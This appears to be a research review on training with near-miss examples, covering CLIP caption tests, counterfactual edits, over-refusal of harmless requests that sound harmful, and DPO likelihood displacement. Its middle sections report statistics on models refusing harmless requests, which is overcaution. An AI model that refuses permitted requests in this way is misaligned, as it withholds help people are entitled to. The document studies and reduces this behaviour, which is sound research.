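The most thorough tests of hard negatives involve CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents images and captions as vectors and scores how well they match. It is trained to find the right caption for an image among many unrelated ones. For a picture of a horse eating grass, the words "horse" and "grass" are usually enough to identify the caption. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words in captions and found that most models matched them to images nearly as well as before. CLIP chose correctly between captions like "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse" only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

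They then fine-tuned CLIP with two kinds of hard negatives: captions with swapped nouns, adjectives or other phrases, and images with similar CLIP embeddings. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 81% on the relations test. Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% on a test of matching adjectives to objects, and from 46% to 86% on choosing the original caption from five different word orders. These tests also rearrange words, so they resemble the training negatives.

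Some near-miss captions were so implausible that a model could reject them without looking at the image, such as one describing grass eating a horse. *SugarCrepe* (2023) introduced a benchmark with more plausible near misses. In a comparison of 100 captions with one word or phrase replaced, people found the new near miss more sensible 29 times and the old one 11 times, with 60 ties. The problem persists, and *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) again notes that models can exploit such clues without access to the images. It checks its own captions by measuring how predictable each one is to a language model.

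#### Rewordings mistaken for changes of meaning

Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, asked whether models trained on near misses could still recognise a correct caption in slightly different words. They give an example with a picture of brown grass:

| Caption | CLIP | After training on near misses | After training on near misses and rewordings |
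|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

CLIP wrongly scores "blue grass" higher than "brown grass". Training on near misses corrects this, but the model then gives "chestnut grass" the lowest score.

Kamath and colleagues built a test with 56,191 such cases and ran CLIP and seven fine-tuned versions of it on them. A model passes a case only if it scores both correct captions above the near miss. They also measured *brittleness*, which is how often the near miss scores between the two correct captions. The table shows results for captions with one word or phrase replaced. DAC-LLM is an earlier model trained on near misses and on new captions written by a language model. Kamath and colleagues trained the models in the two rows below it.

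| Model | Original beats near miss | Both correct captions beat near miss | Brittleness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| Near misses only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Near misses and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| People | 97% | 97% | 0% |

DAC-LLM beats CLIP by 26 points on the usual measure but by only two on the stricter one, which adds a harmless rewording to the test. Five of the seven fine-tuned models still did better than CLIP on these captions under the stricter measure.

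The explanation resembles Joshi and He's. In training, every altered caption was wrong, so a model could succeed by giving any altered caption a low score, without learning which alterations change the meaning. This tendency also carried over from one kind of alteration to another. Models trained on replaced words were often brittle when tested on captions with two phrases swapped.

#### Adding rewordings to the training data

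To train their own model, Kamath and colleagues used a language model to reword 591,753 captions with as few changes as possible. They trained on each original caption with one rewording and one near miss, so each original and its rewording formed a label-preserving pair. These pairs reduced brittleness and raised accuracy on the stricter measure, but lowered accuracy somewhat on the usual one. The model still performed far below humans.

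The rewordings have to be close to the original. One earlier model was trained on near misses, and another on the same data plus loose paraphrases. Adding the paraphrases barely changed accuracy for replaced words on the stricter measure (from 44.5% to 45.0%), and accuracy for swapped phrases fell from 61.6% to 45.4%. A loose paraphrase differs from the original in too many ways for the model to learn which small changes are harmless.

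Harmless rewordings have to cover each kind of edit, because over-sensitivity spread easily from one kind to another but learning to ignore harmless changes did not. A model trained only on swapped phrases, with both near misses and harmless versions, scored 51.6% on replaced words, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on both swaps and replacements. Rewordings can't substitute for near misses. When Kamath and colleagues trained a model on rewordings alone, it chose the original over a near miss with a replaced word 58.5% of the time, less often than CLIP (61.6%), apparently because it had learned that small changes never matter. On swapped phrases it did better than CLIP (64.1% against 60.5%), but well below the model trained on both near misses and rewordings (73.2%).

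#### Recent results with and without hard negatives

Another benchmark, *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset* (2024), also gives each image two correct captions and one near miss. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) used it to retest nine earlier models built to handle near-miss captions. Six of the nine did better than CLIP at telling one correct caption from a near miss with a replaced word, but seven did worse than CLIP when they also had to recognise a reworded correct caption. DAC-LLM scored 89.5% on the first test and 53.7% on the second, while CLIP scored 80.0% and 69.5%.

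Hard negatives seem to have side effects on other tasks. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that NegCLIP lost little on standard tasks, but in Pham and colleagues' tests it classified 55.7% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 63.3% for CLIP. Part of this drop may come from fine-tuning on a narrower set of images rather than from the near misses. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes more serious damage in some models, which matched text to unrelated images after fine-tuning on artificial captions about what is *not* in a picture.

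Pham and colleagues' alternative to near misses is to train the model to match images with short phrases, such as "a red couch", taken from ordinary captions. Many pictures contain a couch and something red, so the model has to learn that the couch itself is red. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model on the same captions, this raised accuracy on replaced words from 85.6% to 88.3% with one correct caption, and from 73.5% to 79.7% with two. ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.9% to 73.5%.

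Some researchers argue that CLIP-like models lose information about which adjective belongs to which object when they compress an image or caption into one vector, and that hard negatives applied afterwards can't restore it. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds instead that the confusion arises when CLIP compares images with text, but not within images or text alone. If that is right, the representations already separate "brown dog, white frisbee" from "white dog, brown frisbee", and training mainly needs to align the image and text representations. A better score on near-miss captions can't show which explanation is correct, because either better representations or better alignment could produce it.

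Other recent work keeps hard negatives but changes how training uses them. *PolyGen* (2026) introduces them only after a period of ordinary training. Delaying them improved results on standard tasks, and the method adds a stricter loss to make up for the later start. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its training method improves further when combined with NegCLIP's negatives.

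### Edits written by language models

Language models can make edits much more cheaply than the workers Kaushik and colleagues paid, who spent five minutes on each one, so developers can choose which cues to target instead of accepting whatever edits people happen to make. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) first finds the two-word phrases that best predict a label in inference data. A language model then rewrites examples containing each phrase, changing the label but keeping the phrase, until the phrase is about equally common with both labels. The method also balances new and old examples during training so that the classifier doesn't forget what it learned before.

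*SALAD* (2025) combines the two traditions by using a language model's label-flipping edits as negatives in a contrastive loss. *CoBA* (2025), like the looser rewrites of 2022, moves away from minimal edits. It breaks a text into simple statements of who did what and aims to reduce several biases at once. It reports better accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, but finds that examples made to correct one model may not help another, so a developer may have to produce new near misses for each new model.

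Language models can also change more than they were asked to. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in models that score answers. Its method uses a language model to improve or worsen one relevant quality of an answer, but other features may shift at the same time. The method therefore adds pairs of answers that differ only in ways irrelevant to the question, and labels each pair a tie. These pairs serve the same purpose as Kamath and colleagues' rewordings.

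Language models can write edits more cheaply than people, but the results are still inconsistent. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on edits by language models in several languages, then tested them on examples that people had edited. On SIB200, a topic classification data set, the edits generally made the classifiers more robust in every language. On an inference data set, they helped in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili but made the English classifiers less robust. This fits Joshi and He's finding that edits help less when a model has better pre-training, since English usually has far more training text than the other three languages. The drop in English also suggests that the poor results for English inference in 2020 were not simply due to the limits of human editors.

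## Can a model learn to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful?

Training can make a model answer many more harmless requests that sound harmful, often while refusing only slightly fewer harmful ones. Showing that the model has learned to recognise harm is harder, because harmful and harmless training requests often differ in other ways too.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but someone who asks how to kill a person may be planning a murder. If a model has mostly seen "kill" in requests it should refuse, it may refuse both. The model needs to separate two correlated concepts, alarming language and harmful intent.

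### Matched requests in XSTest

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 harmless requests for *XSTest* that share vocabulary with harmful ones. The requests cover ten types, with 25 of each, including words with two meanings ("a can of coke"), figures of speech ("killing time"), video games and historical events. The researchers then edited these requests as little as possible to make 200 clearly harmful counterparts. Each request and its counterpart form a minimal pair, in which the harmless request is a near miss for "harmful request".

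A model needs to do well on both halves, because it can get a perfect score on the harmful requests by refusing everything and on the harmless ones by answering everything. The table shows how often models from 2023 fully or partly refused. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the conversation.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
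|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

Adding a safety prompt to Mistral 7B made it refuse more harmful requests, but also more requests that only sounded harmful. Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*, even though its answer acknowledged that the question was about a game. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the models relied too heavily on particular words, and suggested that training on contrasting examples might help.

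### How harmless words become tied to refusal

Safety data can create a correlation between alarming language and harm by using such language far more often than real requests do. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that two widely used sets of harmful requests overuse openly alarming phrases and contain many near-duplicates. Researchers use these sets mainly to test models, so the finding is only indirect evidence about training data.

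A model that learns to refuse harmful requests may come to associate the ordinary phrases in them with refusal too. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains "create a video" and "can you help me". Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* by having GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove the harm but keep everything else. A Llama 3 model with its safety training removed refused 3.6% of the rewritten requests before it was fine-tuned only on harmful requests paired with refusals, and all of them afterward. The fine-tuned model also refused 96% of looser rewrites that left out several of the original details.

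### Adding harmless near misses to the training data

The simplest remedy is to add harmless near misses, paired with helpful answers, to the safety training. Xue and colleagues compared training on 248 of their rewritten requests with training on about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Both versions also included harmful requests paired with refusals.

| Harmless data in the safety training | Everyday requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused | Maths problems refused | Harmful requests not refused |
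|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 5% | 17% | 0% | 86% |
| 22,000 general instructions | 57% | 99.9% | 96% | 1% |
| 248 near misses | 21% | 59% | 1% | 8% |

As the gradient account predicts, the near misses reduced over-refusal much more than about 90 times as many general instructions did. Closer near misses also worked better. Replacing them with looser rewrites raised the refusal rate for everyday requests from 21% to between 55% and 60%.

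As the model improved on harmless requests, it also refused fewer harmful ones. On most of these tests, it still refused more harmless requests than it had before safety training. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss politely worded refusals and answers that only partly help.

#### FalseReject

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced near misses on a larger scale, about 16,000 requests in 44 categories. One language model wrote requests that sounded harmful but were not, and another tried to judge whether they were really unsafe. The process kept a request only if at least one of several other models refused it and a final check found it harmless. People then reviewed the requests in the test set.

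The training responses distinguish safe and unsafe readings of the request, answer the safe one in detail and warn about the other. The team fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from FalseReject. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adding these near misses raised the score on FalseReject's own test from 57% to 99%, and on a separate test of harmless requests from 45% to 65%. Its scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or rose by up to one percentage point.

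These scores can't show how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. A cautious partial answer counts as a success for both harmless and harmful requests, so a model that gave only such answers would score 100% on both. A second experiment suggests the model had learned a generally cautious style. When the team fine-tuned the same base model only on general reasoning examples, it responded safely to 17% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding FalseReject examples raised this to 100%. Every request in FalseReject is meant to be harmless, so the improvement must have come largely from the way the answers were written.

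### Separating the requests before safety training

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), a method developed by researchers at Huawei. DCR is meant to separate the model's internal representations of harmful requests from those of requests that only sound harmful, before the model is taught to refuse.

The researchers first tracked refusals during standard safety training, fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers. As training continued, refusals of harmful requests and of harmless ones that sounded harmful rose together. Early in training, the smallest model had about a 10% chance of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes.

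They also found that harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful had highly similar gradients throughout training. Standard safety training taught the models to refuse without reducing the similarity that made refusals spread to harmless requests.

#### How the contrastive stage works

DCR adds a short contrastive stage before this safety training. It uses 250 harmless requests from XSTest and 500 harmful ones from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two requests from the same set form a positive pair, and two from different sets form a negative pair. DCR applies the loss to the activations at a middle layer (13 in the Qwen models and 15 in Llama) and freezes all later layers during this stage.

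They use Circle loss, which for each request *i* is

*L*ᵢ = log [1 + Σₚ exp(γαₚ(0.75 − *s*ₚ)) × Σₙ exp(γαₙ(*s*ₙ − 0.25))]

- *s*ₚ and *s*ₙ are the cosine similarities of request *i* to the other requests in its positive and negative pairs.
- αₚ is 0.75 − *s*ₚ, or zero if the positive pair is already more similar than 0.75.
- αₙ is *s*ₙ − 0.25, or zero if the negative pair is already less similar than 0.25.
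- γ is 16 and controls how strongly the loss concentrates on difficult pairs.

For a pair that misses its target, the exponent is 16 times the square of the gap. For example, a negative pair with a similarity of 0.65 has a gap of 0.4 and an exponent of 2.56, while at a similarity of 0.35 the exponent is only 0.16. If there is also one positive pair with a similarity of 0.6, which contributes 0.36, lowering the negative pair's similarity from 0.65 to 0.35 reduces the loss from 2.97 to 0.99. Like the losses in the previous section, this one pushes hardest on the hard negatives.

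The stage takes less than a minute of GPU time. It also includes a small language-modelling term to help preserve the model's general abilities.

#### What the theory supports

The researchers offer a proof that reducing the similarity of the activations also reduces gradient similarity, but the proof has a gap. At one step, they assume that the product of two vectors' lengths is no larger than their dot product, apart from a small error. In general, the dot product is no larger than the product of the lengths. For example, two vectors of length 1 at right angles have a dot product of 0, while the product of their lengths is 1. The case for the method therefore depends on the measurements. Gradient similarity between the two kinds of request fell substantially after the contrastive stage, but the researchers measured this on XSTest requests, whose harmless half had been used in that stage.

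#### Results

The team compared DCR with standard safety training and three other approaches. One adds the XSTest requests to the safety training as ordinary examples with helpful answers. The other two, Surgical and SCANS, adjust a trained model's activations to reduce false refusals.

The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model answered, first on XSTest and then averaged over four other tests. The safety column shows the share of responses to harmful requests that an automated classifier judged safe. Answer quality is how often a judge model preferred each model's answers over those of the model with standard safety training, so 50% means no difference.

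| Model and method | XSTest answered | Four other tests, average | Safety | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-1.5B** | | | | |
| Standard | 73% | 77.5% | 72% | 50.0% |
| Standard with XSTest | 75% | 77.5% | 77% | 50.1% |
| Surgical | 81% | 67.5% | 78% | 40.2% |
| SCANS | 83% | 87.5% | 65% | 47.0% |
| DCR | 98% | 88.3% | 81% | 51.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Standard | 66% | 72.0% | 95% | 50.0% |
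| Standard with XSTest | 74% | 77.5% | 95% | 49.9% |
| Surgical | 93% | 88.0% | 93% | 35.7% |
| SCANS | 84% | 82.5% | 94% | 45.5% |
| DCR | 93% | 88.0% | 94% | 45.8% |
| **Llama-3-8B** | | | | |
| Standard | 79% | 81.8% | 93% | 50.0% |
| Standard with XSTest | 84% | 81.8% | 91% | 49.7% |
| Surgical | 72% | 79.3% | 91% | 46.2% |
| SCANS | 84% | 88.3% | 88% | 45.5% |
| DCR | 93% | 91.5% | 91% | 46.0% |

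Compared with standard training, models trained with DCR answered 10 to 16 percentage points more of the harmless requests on the four other tests. Safety fell by one or two points in the larger models and rose by nine in the smallest. Answer quality fell in the larger models, and Llama lost several points on some knowledge tests.

The XSTest near misses helped much less when they were added as ordinary training examples than when the model trained on the contrast directly. Adding them as ordinary examples left the average on the four other tests unchanged for two of the models. The smallest model's result on one of these tests is uncertain, because it is 83% in the main results but 93% in two later analyses with the same settings.

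In the smallest model, extending contrastive training from three epochs (passes through the data) to five raised the XSTest score from 98% to 99% but lowered answer quality from 51.8% to 44.3%.

### Did the model learn harm or style?

DCR used the same 250 harmless XSTest requests for training and evaluation, and the researchers acknowledge that XSTest is not a test of new data. The XSTest score of up to 98% is therefore weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar requests, and the four other tests are better evidence.

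A more serious problem is that the harmless and harmful training requests came from different sources. Researchers wrote the harmless XSTest requests by hand, each as a single English question, while the harmful HH-RLHF prompts came from conversations. Source therefore predicts harm perfectly in the contrastive data (a phi coefficient of 1). The model could achieve a low loss by telling handwritten questions from conversational prompts, without learning anything about harm. The safety training that follows doesn't correct this, because its harmful requests also come from HH-RLHF.

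The researchers did not control for style, but one of their analyses partly addresses the problem. They followed the smallest model's refusals of both harmless and harmful XSTest requests during safety training. The probability of refusal rose for the harmful ones and stayed low for the harmless ones, although the two share a style. Style alone can't explain this. But the model had already trained on those particular harmless requests, so it may have learned to recognise them individually. (The analysis also lists 300 harmful XSTest requests, while XSTest itself has 200.)

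The four other tests make it unlikely that the model had only memorised XSTest. But the harmless requests in those tests and the harmful requests in the safety tests come from different collections, so differences in style could still explain part of the result. A stronger experiment would train on both halves of matched pairs and test on matched pairs from another source. A model that had learned only the style of its training data should do badly on the new pairs.

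### Training with matched requests

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues came closer to this design in *Safety for Whom?* (2026), though without a contrastive loss. They wanted a model to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. Training Qwen3-8B only on refusals of manipulative requests raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%. It also raised the refusal rate on the harmless requests in XSTest, which is not about political persuasion, from 2% to 74%.

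They then used a language model to rewrite harmful training requests as harmless ones on the same topic, and added about 5,000 of these to the training data. They trained on them with a KL penalty and tested the trained model on 1,539 new pairs made from an earlier collection of prompts.

| Training data | Harmless halves refused | Harmful halves refused | Average accuracy on the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
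| Without harmless counterparts | 32.9% | 91.9% | 79.5% |
| With harmless counterparts | 4.2% | 87.7% | 91.8% |

The near misses removed most of the over-refusal but also caused the model to miss about four more harmful requests in every hundred. The overall gain is large, and a difference in source can't explain it because both halves of each test pair came from the same process. But that process also produced the near misses used in training, so the model might have learned some regularity in how that process generates harmless requests. The experiment covers one topic and essentially one model.

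Changing how the training answers are worded can also reduce over-refusal, even without adding near misses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only how the answers to the harmful requests were written. When these answers began with a stock refusal and then explained the reason, the model answered 39% of the harmless XSTest requests. Removing the stock refusal and keeping the explanation raised this to 71%, and explanations that named the requested action raised it to 80%. In all three cases, the model complied with no more than 6% of the harmful requests.

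A model trained on stock refusals learns the same answer to every harmful request, while a specific explanation depends on what the person asked for. A fair test of near misses should therefore use the same style of refusal when training with and without them. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit could come from better answers, as may have happened with FalseReject.

### Over-refusal in current models

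The classic over-refusal tests have become too easy for many leading models, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these tests as close to saturated for the models it examined. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* gives Anthropic's figure for that model's refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests as 0.23%.

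Models can still refuse many harmless requests in specialised subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which covers biological research, Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of trials with harmless prompts, though these used only 12 prompts, each repeated five times. A model can refuse most riskier requests without refusing so many harmless ones. On the *RefusalBench* leaderboard, Grok 4.20 refused 3% of harmless requests and 82% of those with potentially dangerous uses. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4% of harmless requests but only 17% of the riskier ones.

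In some areas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests still rise together. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones.

Individual words still affect refusals. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that eight recent open models had refused and replaced one influential word in each with a synonym not associated with harm. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing a less influential word changed it by at most 2. Each request and its edited version form a label-preserving pair, so a model that responded only to meaning would treat them alike.

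Other superficial changes can have even larger effects. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had to choose between a gamble and a certain outcome. In one version of the task, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The cause is unclear because the safety filter's refusals included no explanation.

Filters that block prompts before the model can respond limit what near-miss training can achieve. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a separate classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 test prompts before Claude Opus 5 could respond, and the model refused another 790. Of the blocked prompts, 517 were harmless. Training the model on near misses would not have prevented those blocks, though the same kind of data might improve the classifier.

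## What happens when the near misses are pairs of answers?

A model learns most clearly from a pair of answers when the better answer differs from the worse one only in what makes it better. But the usual training loss rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two. Training on some very similar pairs therefore makes both answers less likely and a third answer, possibly a much worse one, more likely.

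### Preference training and DPO

In preference training, a model learns from two answers to the same prompt and a label that marks one of them as better. The label may come from a person or from another language model. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to score answers and then train the language model to write answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. Its loss for one pair is

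*L* = −log σ(*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)), where *r*(*y*) = β log [π(*y*) / π₀(*y*)].

- *y*₊ is the preferred answer and *y*₋ is the other one.
- π(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀(*y*) is the probability it gave before this training.
- β sets the scale and is often about 0.1.
- σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*t*), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. With β at 0.1, if the preferred answer becomes twice as likely and the other answer's probability stays the same, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.66. It falls by the same amount if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the other a quarter as likely.

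### Better answers made by revision

Most preference pairs differ in many ways. In one widely used dataset, for example, the two answers are replies to the same Reddit post. If the preferred answer is correct, long and cheerful, and the other is wrong, short and plain, the label fits a preference for any of those qualities, which is the same problem that far misses have.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed creating the better answer in each pair by revising the worse one. In this method, called CLAIR, the model to be trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model improves that answer while changing as little as possible. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to write the answers and GPT-4-turbo to revise them. In one example, the original answer says that two of the restaurants in a table are in Paris, and the revision corrects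 this to three.

They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts each time. They also compared DPO with a loss of their own, APO-zero:

*L* = −σ(*r*(*y*₊)) + σ(*r*(*y*₋)).

This loss has a separate term for each answer, so it raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the other's, whatever the gap between them. The table shows how similar the answers in each kind of pair were, and the largest gain in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama scored 41.45% on it before the training.

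| Preferred answer / other answer | Tokens in common | Characters to change | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision / Llama's answer (CLAIR) | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Better / worse of two Llama answers | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Better / worse of two answers by other models | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer / Llama's answer | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

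GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both the first and last rows, so the strength of the model that wrote them can't explain CLAIR's success. When GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, training on the pairs made Llama worse.

CLAIR's advantage over judged pairs is less certain. Each gain is the best of 18 checkpoints from a single training run. On a later version of the benchmark, CLAIR's best gain was 5.95 points, against 5.35 for pairs of Llama answers. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR still led on both versions. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, pairs of Llama answers did better than CLAIR (7.63 points against 5.08) when each was trained with the loss function that worked best for it.

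The revisions are also far from strict minimal pairs. The average revision takes more than 1,100 character changes, and GPT-4-turbo had instructions to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together. For example, the revision that corrects the number of restaurants also adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The experiment supports limiting irrelevant differences, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing one quality at a time.

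### When both answers become less likely

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied what they call likelihood displacement, in which the DPO loss falls as intended but the preferred answer becomes less likely. They produced it by using DPO to train a model on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected answers were one word each. The table shows the average over ten such prompts, at the point where the preferred word's probability had fallen the most.

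| Model | Preferred word | Other word | Probability of the preferred word | Words that became more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 96% → 27% | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

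The results in the first and third rows are harmless, because the model still agrees but writes the word with different capitalization or an extra space. In the second row, a model that learned to prefer "No" over "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

#### How "No" over "Never" leads to "Yes"

A language model scores each possible next token by the dot product of the token's vector and a vector for the text so far. In this example with invented numbers, the first number in a token's vector stands for negation and the second for how common the word is as a short reply. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (2, −1) and "Yes" (−2, 2), and let the text vector start at (1, 1). If the token vectors stay fixed, training with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the text vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0, 2). The negation that the two words share cancels out, so training pushes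 only towards common short replies and raises the score of "Yes" more than that of "No".

| Vector for the text | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| (1, 2) | 87% | 2% | 12% |
| (1, 3) | 73% | 0.2% | 27% |
| (1, 5) | 27% | less than 0.1% | 73% |

Each step makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", so the loss keeps falling. But the vector for "Yes" lies further in the direction of the update than the vector for "No" does, so "Yes" eventually becomes more likely than "No". Razin and colleagues proved that when answers are one word long, the preferred word's probability tends to fall more when its vector is more similar to the other word's, and when the vectors of other likely words point in the direction of the difference between the two. Contrastive losses can discard shared features for a similar reason.

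#### The CHES score

For longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which the model predicts each token. Let *S*₊ be the sum of these vectors over the preferred answer, and *S*₋ the sum over the other. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of the pair is

CHES = *S*₊ · *S*₋ − |*S*₊|².

If *S*₊ is (3, 1) and *S*₋ is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If *S*₋ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. The theory predicts that pairs with higher scores cause more displacement.

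To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained on each group separately. Preferred answers in low-scoring groups gained probability, while those in higher-scoring groups lost it, with larger losses at higher scores. Neither edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, nor the similarity of the two answers' final hidden embeddings predicted displacement.

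#### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, displacement made the models refuse less often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a refusal counted as better than a harmful answer. If both were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model chose between them. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Nothing in the training encouraged helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

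In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Like "No" and "Never", they agreed on the point that mattered, so training changed the model based on their other differences. Pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have lower CHES scores (after adjusting for length), and training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a loss term that directly raises the preferred answer's probability also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less than filtering did.

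### Why both findings can hold

The two findings are based on different measures of similarity. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared the texts, while Razin and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors and found that edit distance was a poor guide to displacement. Two refusals may share few words but have similar vectors, and a small edit that turns a refusal into a harmful answer may change its vectors a lot.

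The pairs also differ in whether the preference label reflects a difference in quality. A CLAIR revision usually corrects or improves the original answer. Most of the pairs in the refusal experiment compared two acceptable refusals, so they were label-preserving pairs that had been given a preference label. A near miss should have a real fault, and two equally good answers should count as a tie.

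The choice of loss seems to explain much of the rest. On the first version of MixEval-Hard, CLAIR pairs gave a best gain of only 0.55 points with DPO but 7.65 with APO-zero, which directly raises the preferred answer's probability. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the probabilities of held-out answers and found that DPO behaved like APO-zero at first but later resembled a variant designed to make both answers less likely. Even so, DPO on CLAIR pairs gained 5.05 points on the later version of the benchmark. Displacement is often harmless, and a benchmark of factual questions may not reveal harmful displacement.

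Length may also matter. CHES tends to be lower when the preferred answer is the longer one. Llama's answers grew by 966 characters after DPO on CLAIR pairs, which suggests that the revisions were longer than the originals. If so, their length may have prevented some displacement.

#### Later work on displacement

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) showed in experiments that training on one pair also changes the probability of related answers in other pairs. The researchers suggest that this interference can lower the probability of preferred answers, which fits the gradient account of spillover.

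Other researchers have changed the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the part of DPO that keeps the model close to its starting point. The paper derives a condition that such a loss must meet to resist displacement, though there is no proof that meeting it is sufficient. SquaredPO, one loss that meets the condition, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

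Filtering out similar pairs may discard the most informative examples for training on near misses. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs. Its curriculum-based method, MixDPO, did better with Llama-3-8B than two methods that add a term to the DPO loss to keep the preferred answer likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also uses ambiguous pairs, treating them as evidence about which direction is better without applying a DPO-style loss to them directly. These results suggest that the trouble with similar pairs comes partly from how DPO uses them, and that developers need not always discard them.

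### Reward models trained on controlled pairs

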